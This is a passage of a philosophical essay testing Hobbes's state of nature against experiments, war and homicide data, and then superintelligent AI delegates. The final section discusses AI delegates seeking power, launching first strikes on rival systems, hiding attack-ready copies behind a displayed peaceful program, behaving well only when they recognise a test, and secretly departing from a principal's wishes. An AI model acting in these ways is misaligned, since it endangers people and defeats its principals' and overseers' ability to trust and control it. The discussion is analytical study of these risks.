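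A small head start was the most dangerous condition. Nine of the 30 favoured players struck in the first round, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when only half a rocket separated the two sides. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This supports part of what Hobbes says about equality, since pairs were more likely to fight when the weaker player could soon overtake the stronger. But pairs with exactly equal arsenals almost never fought, because both players would have been destroyed. The players also chose how many rockets to buy, so some of the wide gaps may reflect peaceable partners.

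With trade, the two players could split AU$7 each round if they agreed on the shares. If they didn't agree, each received only their ordinary, smaller earnings for the round. They nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares. A strike ended the trading for good, which made attacking much more expensive. Strikes fell from 70% to 27%, even though players bought about as many rockets as before to protect themselves against an attack.

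Of the players who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. These answers deserve some suspicion. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* analyses 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which the leaders of attacking parties tended to disguise exploitation as self-defence. In experiments, readers readily believed claims of self-defence, whether or not they were true. People's behaviour when the threat is removed is better evidence of their motives than their own explanations.

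In theory, nobody in the arms-race game should arm or strike. A strike in the last round costs money and brings in nothing, so a rational player won't make one. The other player can work this out and so needs no rockets in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with "super-rational" advisers might come close to this peace, although even a slight doubt about the other side's rationality can upset it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, each further step of reasoning brings more people into the war, because the players know that some people gain by attacking. Peace in the arms-race game would require everyone to know that nobody does.

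In a later experiment, *Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2023), players could gain by fighting. A rising power makes an offer to a declining one, which can accept it or fight. If the declining power waits, it is less likely to win next time. There were fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit itself to later offers, when players could communicate, and when they played repeatedly. None of these remedies requires a ruler, but something has to make a commitment binding, and in a laboratory the experimenter can do that.

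### Anarchy in which theft pays

Other experiments restored competition, which Hobbes named as the first cause of quarrel. In 2008, Powell and Wilson created what they called Hobbesian jungles, small societies in which players could rob one another and had no way to talk. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, adapted this design to see whether people would form the protective associations that Nozick describes. They ran twelve sessions of six students each. All the players could use a public chat room, and in half the sessions they could also form groups.

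Each student starts with 19 to 29 units, depending on the results of a quiz. Units earn money every second unless their owner turns them into offence or defence. The chance that a theft succeeds is the attacker's offence divided by the sum of the attacker's offence and the victim's defence. A single unit of offence always succeeds against someone with no defence. The stolen unit earns as much as the offensive unit would have earned if it had not been converted, and the thief can try again after 20 seconds. Greed is therefore enough to explain the attacks. A first strike is also not decisive, since the victim usually loses one unit at a time and can respond.

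Smith and colleagues measured the share of all units that people left to earn money. It averaged 35% in the sessions without groups and 28% in those with groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student with an average endowment would have made $44.35 in complete peace, but the actual average was $14.50. Even with chat, the sessions without groups were on average no more peaceful than Powell and Wilson's silent ones.

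Individual sessions varied widely around these averages, from 12% to 88%. Four of the twelve six-player groups reached complete peace without an enforcer, and in each of them someone had repeatedly urged the others to stop stealing. In the most peaceful session, the players discussed who owed what to whom and began returning what they had taken. When one of them later broke the truce, the victim took a unit back and there were no more thefts. In another session, several players wanted a pact but never secured one because one player, who stayed mostly silent, kept stealing.

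The results are weaker evidence against Nozick than they seem. In one session all six players belonged to the same group and went on robbing one another as much as before. But the rules gave a group no way to expel a thief, and its shared defence didn't protect members from each other. Nozick's agencies judge quarrels between their own clients, which these groups couldn't do. Smith and colleagues suspect that grouping also encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. Players said "they" or "them" about ten times per session when they could form groups and about twice when they couldn't.

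### Adding a government

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, came closer to testing a common power. In each of 30 rounds, ten players choose whether to produce goods or prey on the producers. Producers also decide how much time to spend on defence. In a second version, an eleventh player acts as the government and sets one level of defence for all producers. This player earns the same as a producer.

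Predation is profitable in this game unless producers defend themselves heavily. With the numbers Duffy and Kim chose, their equations predict that without a government, about 77% of players will become predators and the remaining producers will spend about 77% of their time on defence. The groups ended up near this prediction, but producers often defended themselves too little, which attracted more predators. In a few rounds of one session, everybody became a predator, so nobody produced anything.

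With a government, predation almost disappeared. The government's best choice is to make producers spend 80% of their time on defence, which is just enough to make predation unprofitable. By the same equations, each person then earns nearly four times as much as under anarchy, but only a fifth of what they would earn if nobody needed defence. Some players acting as the government tried to move towards that better outcome, with little success.

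This is good evidence that central coordination can help when attack is profitable. But the government's only power was to make producers protect themselves, and it didn't catch or punish predators. The players also didn't choose the government, and Duffy and Kim paid it the same as a producer, which removed the danger that Locke thought an absolute ruler would pose.

*Competition or Collusion* reports an experiment on armed elites who sell protection to peasants. When the elites had greater access to the peasants, they fought one another much more but extracted less tribute than when access was limited. Nozick and Huemer both rely on competition between protectors, and in this experiment competition restrained what the protectors took but increased violence between them.

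None of these experiments fines the player who strikes first in a game where attacking wins nothing. That would be the most direct test of a narrow enforcer, and it would be easy to run. In the 2017 version of the button game, a fine of just over 400 yen would make striking first worse than being struck, so even a player certain of an attack would do better to wait. In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) have registered an experiment with a related penalty. A declining power can impose economic sanctions on a rising one, so the threatened party does the punishing, as in Locke's state of nature. They predict that close economic ties will keep the peace because the threat of severe sanctions will restrain the rising power.

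### Small sums and a state outside

A victim in these games loses roughly the price of a meal or, at worst, an hour's pay. People may press a button more readily than they would shoot someone, but they also have less reason to fear an opponent who can only press a button. The attack rates therefore can't be applied to conflicts with lives at stake. Differences in attack rates between versions of a game are more reliable, because the stakes are equally small in each version, but even those differences might change if victims died.

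Short games probably make people look more warlike. The button game lasts a minute or less, and the players never meet again, so they can't build reputations or develop the habits Hume describes. Smith and colleagues gave their societies 40 minutes, and one session ended before a truce could take effect.

These experiments also don't create complete anarchy. In the game with protective groups, the experimenters let students rob one another freely, which Hobbes's sovereign would have stopped first, but they did regulate speech, as he would have. They threatened to send anyone who swore or made threats in the chat room home without their earnings. The software carried out every transfer, nobody could steal a unit of defence, and everyone could count on being paid.

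Participants also arrive with habits learned under a government. Those habits might make them more trusting than people who have never had police to call. But if Taylor is right that states weaken voluntary cooperation, they might also make participants worse at keeping the peace by themselves. Experiments on students in Japan, Australia and the United States can't show which effect is stronger, because the students all grew up under a state.

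## Wars, stateless societies and the historical record

Hobbes's claims can be tested against wars between governments, where the stakes are much higher than in laboratory experiments. If he was right about fear, many wars should have begun because one side expected the other to attack.

### How often fear has started a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 on a standard list of conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. That count may be too high, since Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, questions the usual description of the 1967 war as preemptive.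 The Carnegie Council cites Reiter's three cases but adds that preventive wars are common, judging by attackers' stated reasons, which are often unreliable.

Reiter's main explanation is that striking first hurts a state politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but decided against an air strike largely because they would need American help and didn't want to look like the aggressor. The United States acted as a weak enforcer, with no authority over Israel beyond its ability to withhold support.

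Uncertainty also discourages governments from attacking first. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, calls situations like Israel's in 1967, with a large first-strike advantage and a seemingly certain threat, extremely rare. If war would be far worse than the status quo, even a slight doubt that the enemy will attack can make waiting better, as it did for the United States in the Cuban missile crisis. People in an assurance game behave the same way when they are below the tipping point.

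Hobbes's "anticipation" includes preventive attack, so Reiter's count is too narrow to test all of it. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted preemptive and preventive attacks together in 79 wars from 1816 to 1997. He used databases that label a state "revisionist" if it wanted to overturn the existing situation, and he treated all other states as content with it. He then inferred motives from who attacked whom.

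| Attacker and target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| Content state attacks revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Content state attacks content state | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist attacks revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist attacks content state | 53 | No |

The range is therefore 19% to 33%. Lindley bases his best estimate of 29% on the relative strength of the two sides. Attackers in the first row had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for those in the last row. Attackers in the eleven doubtful wars averaged closer to 45%, so he counts eight of these wars as preemptive or preventive. I think this step is weak, because wars between equally strong states that both sought conquest would produce a similar average. The labels also put the American war in Vietnam in the first row, which Lindley admits many analysts would dispute.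 The databases don't record how imminent a threat was, so they can't be used to determine how many of his 23 wars were preemptive.

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), used histories and documents to try to identify the motives for 94 wars since 1648, each involving at least one great or rising power. Standing, meaning a state's rank among others, was a motive in 62 of them, security in 18 or 19 (he gives both figures), revenge in 11 and material interest in 8. Standing, security and material interest roughly match glory, diffidence and competition, Hobbes's three causes of quarrel. Lebow had already argued that standing was the main cause of war, although he says he favoured the rival motives in doubtful cases. He coded only the states that started wars, and concedes that security is a primary concern for their targets. His numbers are therefore evidence that fear seldom starts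 great-power wars, but weaker evidence that governments aren't afraid.

Lebow's later book, *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), examined 88 uses of force since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. The leaders often had the information they needed and ignored it. This is a problem for any model in which war results from careful reasoning about an opponent. It also suggests that inspections and honest messages would help less than they do in the models, at least when the people receiving the information are reckless or don't want to believe it.

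If fear of being struck first were a major cause of war, wars should be more frequent when weapons and geography favour the attacker. Robert Jervis made an influential version of this argument in 1978. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) found that war seems to have been less frequent when attackers had the advantage. Perhaps governments are more careful about small quarrels when losing one could mean losing everything.

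None of these counts includes the crises in which both sides were frightened and nobody attacked, so they can't show how likely fear is to lead to war. One important example is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could expect a hostile Soviet Union to acquire them. This is close to the case in which Hobbes advises securing a weaker person's obedience while that person is still weaker. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, probably because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

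### July 1914

The First World War is the usual example of a war that began because each side was afraid to move second. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria declared war on Serbia with German backing. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Each of these powers planned to mobilise by calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail, on a timetable its generals had prepared years earlier. An army that mobilised late would still be getting off its trains when the enemy arrived.

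Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues in detail that fear of being late helped cause the war. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government on 29 July that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Austrians the next day that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". A Russian general feared losing the war before his country was ready to fight.

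Short delays would have mattered less if each government had been sure of noticing the other's preparations at once. Russia's army had learned in 1912 that Austria had secretly mobilised near its border, and was determined not to let that happen again. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, seems to have thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany knowing. His ministry was stunned when the German ambassador turned up on the first morning of mobilisation with one of the red posters calling up the reservists.

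The generals were mostly wrong about the advantage of striking first, though believing in it can be enough to start a war. Van Evera calculates that governments detected most major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two, so going first could gain a lead of at most two to four days. By Joffre's rule, that lead was worth 20 to 48 miles of French territory. Van Evera thinks even this estimate is too high, because machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger than attack.

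Germany had a more concrete reason for haste. Its plan to attack France through Belgium required capturing the railway junction at Liège with its tunnels and bridges intact. Moltke thought his troops could do this only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. Mobilising was therefore almost the same as going to war for Germany, whereas Russia could in principle have kept its army at the frontier while diplomats talked.

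Van Evera admits that direct evidence of leaders' motives is scarce and that he has to infer them from what the leaders believed and did. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues read the same evidence differently in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy, because the continental powers had hardly begun to discuss what a settlement might look like. But he thinks that Germany was reacting to Russian moves, and that leaders in all three countries wanted to fight before their position got worse.

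Dale Copeland replies that only Germany wanted a preventive war. In his view, its leaders preferred a continental war to a small one against Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. France and Russia mobilised because they believed, correctly, that Germany was about to fight. Stephen Schuker agrees that Germany was responsible but doubts that the war should even be called "preventive", since German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would attack them. Jervis thinks German fears of a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable. The National Interest's *The Great War* reports that historians now give less weight to accident and inflexible timetables than to German responsibility.

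If Copeland is right, 1914 was more like Kavka's moderates facing a dominator than two peaceful parties frightening each other into war. The moderates prepared to fight because they had correctly identified the dominator. Fear of moving late still helps to explain why the crisis moved so fast in its last week and why nobody could stop it. But if one great power preferred to fight that summer, better warning and slower mobilization would probably not have been enough to keep the peace.

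### Violent death without a state

Hobbes's argument is mainly about individuals, so life in stateless societies is a closer test of it. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker collected figures on such societies to support Hobbes's view that a state makes people safer. At 21 archaeological sites, war had caused an average of about 15% of deaths, with a range from zero to 60%. In 27 stateless societies described by ethnographers, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 a year, a rate at which roughly 15% of people would die in war over thirty years. Pinker's figure for the whole world in the twentieth century is about 60 per 100,000 a year, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines.

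The average covers enormous differences between societies and depends on which ones are in the sample. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 2013 that Pinker's archaeological list gives too much weight to sites known for their violence. Many of the living societies also farmed or had chiefs, and some had acquired steel weapons or lost land to colonists before anyone studied them. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg looked only at bands of mobile foragers, probably the best guide to how people lived before farming. In 21 such societies they found 148 lethal incidents, 69 of them among a single people, the Tiwi of northern Australia. The incidents look more like murder than war, since more than half had a lone killer and most arose from personal quarrels or similar causes.

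Homicide rates in small societies are unstable because they rest on so few deaths. In a band of 100 people, one killing every twenty years is an annual rate of 50 per 100,000, about five times the American murder rate at its peak in 1980. Most members of such a band would see only two or three killings in their lives. An ethnographer who stayed for two years would probably record either no killings or a single one, which would give a rate of 500 per 100,000.

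Karl Widerquist, a philosopher, and Grant McCall, an anthropologist, examined this evidence in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017). They distinguish a weak claim, that stateless societies tend to be more violent than states, from a strong claim, that violence is bound to be intolerable without a state. They think the evidence favours the weak claim and refutes the strong one, because some stateless peoples have kept violence fairly low. They add that in arguments like Hobbes's everyone is supposed to be better off under a state, but the poorest and most persecuted people in many states have lived worse than foragers.

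I think they are right about the strong claim, which a few good counterexamples are enough to refute. But the peaceful cases are often small bands whose members can walk away from a quarrel, as Rousseau's savage could, and this is no help to people who can't leave. The weak claim doesn't establish Hobbes's explanation, because modern states differ from forager bands in wealth, schooling, medicine and population as well as in having police. The figures are also little evidence of motive, and when people in stateless societies explain why they fight, they often talk about revenge. Revenge can be connected to fear, since a reputation for it may deter attacks, but avenging a dead brother isn't a preemptive attack.

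### Who did the enforcing

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no king, army or police force. From about 930 until it submitted to the Norwegian king in 1262–64, a national assembly made law and heard disputes, and its only paid official was a man who recited the law. A farmer attached himself to one of several dozen chieftains and could in principle switch to another. If someone killed his brother, he had to bring the case and carry out the judgment himself. A poor farmer could transfer his claim to a stronger man, who would pursue it for a share of the compensation. A killer who refused to pay became an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty, and sheltering him was illegal.

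The enforcers were therefore the victim's family, a chieftain and everyone willing to shun or hunt the outlaw. The economist David Friedman argued in 1979 that this worked well. He estimated that even in the civil wars of the order's last fifty years, the killing rate was about the same as the United States murder rate when he was writing. His count depends on sagas, which may leave out the deaths of unimportant people. The order lasted about three centuries, longer than most constitutions. But by the thirteenth century, a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies, which left farmers little choice of protector. Much as Hobbes would have predicted, those families fought one another until the Icelanders accepted a king.

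Prisoners in California can't use the law to collect a drug debt. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek explains how gangs came to enforce these debts. When prisons were smaller, inmates knew one another's reputations and followed an informal code. As the prisons filled with strangers, the code broke down, and from the late 1950s gangs replaced it. Each gang answers for its members. If one of them fails to pay a dealer from another group, his own gang pays the debt, makes him work it off or beats him. Otherwise nobody would trade with any of its members, and the dispute could start a riot, which would lead the guards to lock everyone in their cells and stop all trade.

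The gangs can therefore discipline their own members, which the groups in the protective-association experiment could not do. The history also fits Hume's explanation of why small groups can do without government well, since reputation worked until there were too many prisoners to keep track of. But the gangs use a great deal of violence, and a new prisoner has little choice but to join one, usually of his own race. The gangs also operate inside state-run prisons, where guards limit weapons and can break up fights, so we can't tell from these prisons what the gangs would do with no authority above them.

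### Homicide and the growth of states

Europe offers a comparison over time within roughly the same societies. In 2003 the criminologist Manuel Eisner assembled hundreds of local estimates of homicide from coroners' rolls, court records and later statistics. These are his averages for western Europe:

| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
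| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The steepest fall in homicide came between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when kings were disarming nobles, replacing private feuds with royal courts and raising taxes to pay for it. This timing closely fits Hobbes's argument that a sovereign reduces violence. Most of the fall came too early for modern surgery to have made much difference.

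But the fall in homicide doesn't closely match the strength of governments. Parts of Italy had capable administrations early, yet the Italian rate was still above 10 per 100,000 people in the nineteenth century, while England's was below 2. Over the same centuries more people learned to read, upper-class men stopped settling insults with swords, and churches and employers demanded more self-control. The sociologist Norbert Elias thought the state had taught people to restrain their impulses. If so, the sovereign deserves credit for some of these changes. Others may have happened without a sovereign, or made people easier to govern. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to fear of punishment.

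The records also depend on the state. English coroners investigated sudden deaths partly because the crown could collect fines and confiscate property. Figures are usually missing where no ruler had an interest in counting deaths, so Eisner's series compares weak states with strong ones and has no stateless period as a baseline.

### Deaths caused by governments

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people governments kill. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. That is roughly 70 per 100,000 a year, more than ten times the world's present homicide rate and about twice that of medieval Europe. Many scholars think his total is too high, because he combined estimates of very uneven quality and blamed governments for many deaths from famine. Even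 half that rate, about 35 per 100,000, would exceed the homicide rate of almost every country today.

Adding these deaths brings states much closer to the more peaceful stateless societies, but it doesn't reverse Pinker's comparison, since 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year is still far below 524. A world average also hides the worst cases. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved to death around a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, a rate of over 5,000 per 100,000 a year, which is about ten times Pinker's average for stateless societies. Such rulers, whom Locke compared to lions, are rarer than the dangerous neighbours he compared to foxes, but Hobbes was wrong if he thought no ruler could do as much harm as anarchy.

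By Rummel's count, totalitarian governments were responsible for about 138 million of the 169 million deaths, and democracies for about two million. This doesn't prove that divided power saves lives, because countries with elections and independent courts also tend to be richer and have fewer civil wars. Hobbes could add that some of the killing happened while rivals fought for control, as in Russia after 1917. But Stalin had no serious rival left when his police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

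## Whether Hobbes's premises hold for superintelligent delegates

Unlike the people and governments in the historical record of war and killing, a superintelligent delegate might be able to restore itself from a backup and let a rival read its plans line by line. It might also become much stronger overnight. Some of Hobbes's premises could therefore be less true of delegates than of people, and others more true.

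### Equality

Hobbes thought the weakest person could kill the strongest, partly because even the strongest has to sleep. Delegates don't sleep, and some would have far more computing power than others. A rich principal's delegate might use a thousand times as much as a poor principal's to find weaknesses in other systems and repair its own.

In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence would eliminate the rest, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take a simple model of this contest from cybersecurity research. An attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every system has 20 flaws, and that a strong delegate has a 99% chance of finding each one and a weak delegate has a 50% chance. If the strong delegate attacks the weak one, it is almost certain to get in. If the weak one attacks, each flaw gives it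 a chance of 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, so its overall chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. Many weak delegates searching together could raise this to at most 18%, the chance that the strong delegate has missed at least one flaw.

These odds are very uneven, but Hobbes's equality requires only that the weak be able to do the greatest harm to the strong. A 10% chance of losing everything is enough to frighten a billionaire. Instead of attacking the billionaire's computers, a weak delegate could also help its principal make an airborne pathogen, which could kill the billionaire despite the stronger delegate's protection.

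A much larger gap in computing power between delegates would make Hobbes's war less likely without making the weak safer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, because people who step on an anthill don't need a strategy for fighting ants. A delegate in the ant's position would have good reason to be afraid but would gain nothing by attacking first. Hobbes also thought that irresistible power leads to a master instead of a general war. His premise therefore holds for delegates only if the gaps in computing power stay small enough for the weak to remain dangerous.

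### Vulnerability

An attacker can destroy a running copy of a delegate without destroying the delegate. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who thinks war between advanced AIs is close to certain, concedes that an attacker would have to eliminate every backup, including dormant copies hidden on other machines. A. Nobody replies that the attacker would wait until it could reach all of them. But an attacker that can wait is under little pressure to strike first, and one copy it can't find may be enough to deter it.

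Backups also weaken the best Hobbesian reply to Hume and Taylor, which is that the victim of a first betrayal may not survive to learn from it. A restored delegate can work out who attacked it, warn others and refuse to deal with the attacker again. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a smaller loss for the victim was enough to prevent a general war.

Principals can't be restored from a backup. If a delegate runs its principal's insulin pump, an hour offline may kill her even if the software is then restored perfectly. Restoring a delegate also doesn't return money that has left an account. The premise is therefore weaker for the software than for its principals, who could reduce their own exposure by not delegating some things.

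### Opacity

Hobbes assumed that nobody can be sure of another person's intentions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) asked what would change if programs that act for people, such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay, could read one another's code.

In his set-up, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text, and a computer then runs both. Take the prisoner's dilemma between the householder and the burglar, where mutual peace is worth 1 to each, a lone attacker gets 1.5, a lone victim gets −0.5, and mutual attack is worth 0. Suppose both submit this program:

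*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold fire. Otherwise, shoot.*

The programs' texts match, so both hold fire and each player gets 1. If the burglar submits any other program, the texts no longer match, the householder's program shoots, and the burglar gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, which is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. He proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome of any game, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

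The players need no second meeting, reputation or later punishment. In Hobbes's state of nature, a man who disarms first has to trust his enemy to follow, but here nobody goes first, because each program's restraint depends on the other's code. Someone still has to make sure that the computer runs the programs the players exchanged, but that takes much less power than a sovereign has.

Matching texts is also a fragile way to make peace. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in one program would make the two attack each other, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) therefore proposed a more robust alternative. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it, such a program holds fire with a small probability ε without looking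 at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its simulated action.

When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which starts a chain of simulations. The chain ends when one program holds fire without running a simulation, and the rest copy it. If ε is 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. A program that always shoots gets 1.5 against such a program only 5% of the time, or 0.075 on average, which is far worse than peace. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number can grow without limit. A society of billions therefore couldn't simply have every delegate simulate all the others.

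A third kind of program shoots unless it can prove, in a proof below a set length, that its opponent will hold fire against it. When two copies meet, each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find one if the permitted length is large enough, even though the requirement looks circular. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this. Such a program never holds fire while its opponent shoots, because it must first prove that the opponent will hold fire too.

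Transparency makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If the burglar's program always shoots, the householder can't do better than shoot too, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium even if the programs can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful ones spread. When the programs could read one another completely, every population they sampled reached full cooperation. Cooperation generally fell as the programs could read less of one another.

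Delegates would be much harder to read than these programs. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large network will do. Two delegates could still check that their weights are identical without understanding them. But they would have different instructions and memories, some of them private, so identical weights wouldn't guarantee identical behaviour.

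A delegate might instead write a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models do this, and note that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify such code. But the code can reassure others only if the delegate is unable to act in any other way. A delegate could show its rival a peaceful program while a hidden copy on a rented server prepares an attack, or show the program it is really running and replace it a second later.

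Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, as if neither player could read the other's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual attack. In an assurance game, peace remains stable, but each player must again guess whether the other will keep it. Tests have the same weakness, because a delegate that recognises a test can behave well in it and attack later.

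Delegates need proof that the code they inspected is the code that is running, and that no other copy can act in its place. Secure hardware of the kind ARIA is considering might provide the first proof. The second is harder, since it means proving that something doesn't exist anywhere. Showing code to a rival may also reveal flaws that the rival can exploit. Engineers haven't solved these problems yet. If they did, delegates would be much less opaque to each other than people are.

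### First-strike advantage

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first strike with three lengths of time: the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack, the time needed to put up a defence, and the lag between the leading AI and the one behind it. If the leader attacks, it succeeds when

attack time < lag + defence time,

because the follower starts later and then has to build its defence. If the follower attacks while the leader is building a defence, it succeeds only when

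attack time + lag < defence time.

Suppose one delegate receives an upgrade three hours before another, and that a defence takes eight hours.

| Attack time | Leader attacks | Follower attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **12 hours** | Fails (12 > 3 + 8) | Fails (12 + 3 > 8) |
| **7 hours** | Succeeds (7 < 3 + 8) | Fails (7 + 3 > 8) |
| **4 hours** | Succeeds (4 < 3 + 8) | Succeeds (4 + 3 < 8) |

The mutual fear Hobbes describes arises only under the conditions in the last row, where each side can destroy the other by attacking first. With an attack time of seven hours, the follower has good reason to fear the leader but can't protect itself by attacking, so the danger is that the leader will prey on it. With an attack time of twelve hours, both sides can defend themselves.

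If a provider upgraded every delegate at the same moment, nobody would have a leader's advantage. But if an attack still took four hours and a defence eight, everyone could destroy everyone else, and the equal upgrades would have produced the situation Hobbes described.

Which row applies depends on how attack and defence improve. For the earlier system with 20 flaws, we assume that attacker and defender search equally well and independently. If each finds 5% of the flaws, the attacker gets in about 62% of the time. If each finds 50%, the attacker almost always gets in. Its chance is back to 62% when each finds 95%, then falls to 18% at 99% and 2% at 99.9%. Superintelligent defenders might eventually make attack hopeless, but the period before that could be very dangerous, and new software brings new flaws.

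Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack in most cases, but they assume the AIs seek power, don't bargain and value victory far above peace. A delegate whose principal wants to be left alone would gain little from victory. They also find that attacking is less attractive when an AI doesn't know whether it is ahead, because it is then less likely to win and more likely to need its own defence.

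Having many rivals has a similar effect on an attacker that wants to defeat them all. If it has an independent 95% chance against each of 100 rivals, its chance of defeating all of them is only 0.6%. A delegate that fears a single neighbour needs to defeat only that neighbour, but it must then worry about what the other 99 will do.

### Conquerors

According to A. Nobody, a single AI built to destroy its rivals would force all the others to strike first, even if 99% of them preferred to cooperate. Baliga and Sjöström's model allows this only under demanding conditions. In their milder case, where some people would never attack no matter what they feared, one committed attacker in a billion frightens only about six others into attacking. In the harsher case, without such people, everyone attacks. The fear takes just over a hundred steps of reasoning to reach everyone, and a gap in the range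 of people's willingness to attack would stop it. Superintelligent delegates might reason that far, although people never would.

A conqueror among delegates could also do damage without anyone reasoning about him. If one principal in a million is aggressive, there are about 8,000 of them in the world. An ordinary person may never meet one, but a delegate that deals with a million strangers a year has a 63% chance of meeting an aggressive principal's delegate in that year. In Vanderschraaf's simulations, a few bad experiences like this turn moderates into attackers. An aggressive principal with enough money could run thousands of copies of its delegate, so the share of aggressive delegates might be much larger than the share of aggressive people.

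Even a delegate with a peaceful principal might seek power. Goldstein repeats a common argument in AI safety that power and resources help an AI achieve almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals may all seek more of both. Reliable limits on what delegates may do for their principals would reduce this risk and the risk from aggressive principals. But those limits would have to hold for every provider, and for people who run modified models on their own machines. This premise needs only a few delegates without such limits, so it is hard to refute, and it is probably stronger for delegates than for people.

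### Whose fear counts

Hobbes's people judge their own danger and risk their own lives, whereas a delegate judges danger for someone else. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes the developers set. Most people are at least somewhat risk averse, so the two kinds would often act differently.

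Copying a cautious principal could make a delegate more or less aggressive, depending on which choice could lead to the outcome the principal fears most. In Schelling's assurance game, a householder who weighs gains and losses equally shoots only if she thinks the probability *p* that the burglar will fire is above one half. If she gives double weight to the loss from being shot at, holding fire is worth 1 − 2*p* to her and shooting is worth 0.5 − 0.5*p*, so she shoots once *p* is above one third. But if a failed attack would bring terrible retaliation, the same caution would hold her back.

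It is also hard to learn a principal's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known pair of choices. In the first, people are certain to win $1 million unless they trade an 11% chance of it for a 10% chance of $5 million, and most refuse. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way, and most accept the same trade. A delegate that observed only one of these choices would misjudge its principal.

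The philosopher Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk depends on whether an artificial agent acts for its user or for someone responsible for many such agents, such as a designer or regulator. An individual can reasonably avoid a gamble that is good on average, but a designer whose agents take millions of such gambles should be risk neutral, because the good and bad results will almost certainly average out. This argument is sensible for self-driving cars, whose accidents are mostly separate events. It is less convincing for war between delegates, because a general war would harm everyone at once and the results would not average out.

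Thoma also reports that if owners choose their cars' ethical settings, each may choose a selfish one, although all would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. Principals could likewise each tell their delegates to strike if they see a 10% chance of attack, although everyone would be safer if all delegates waited until the chance was much higher. A delegate that secretly waited longer than its principal wanted might help keep the peace, but it would be risking her life without her consent. It would be better to let principals openly accept a common threshold, on condition that other delegates can prove they use it too.

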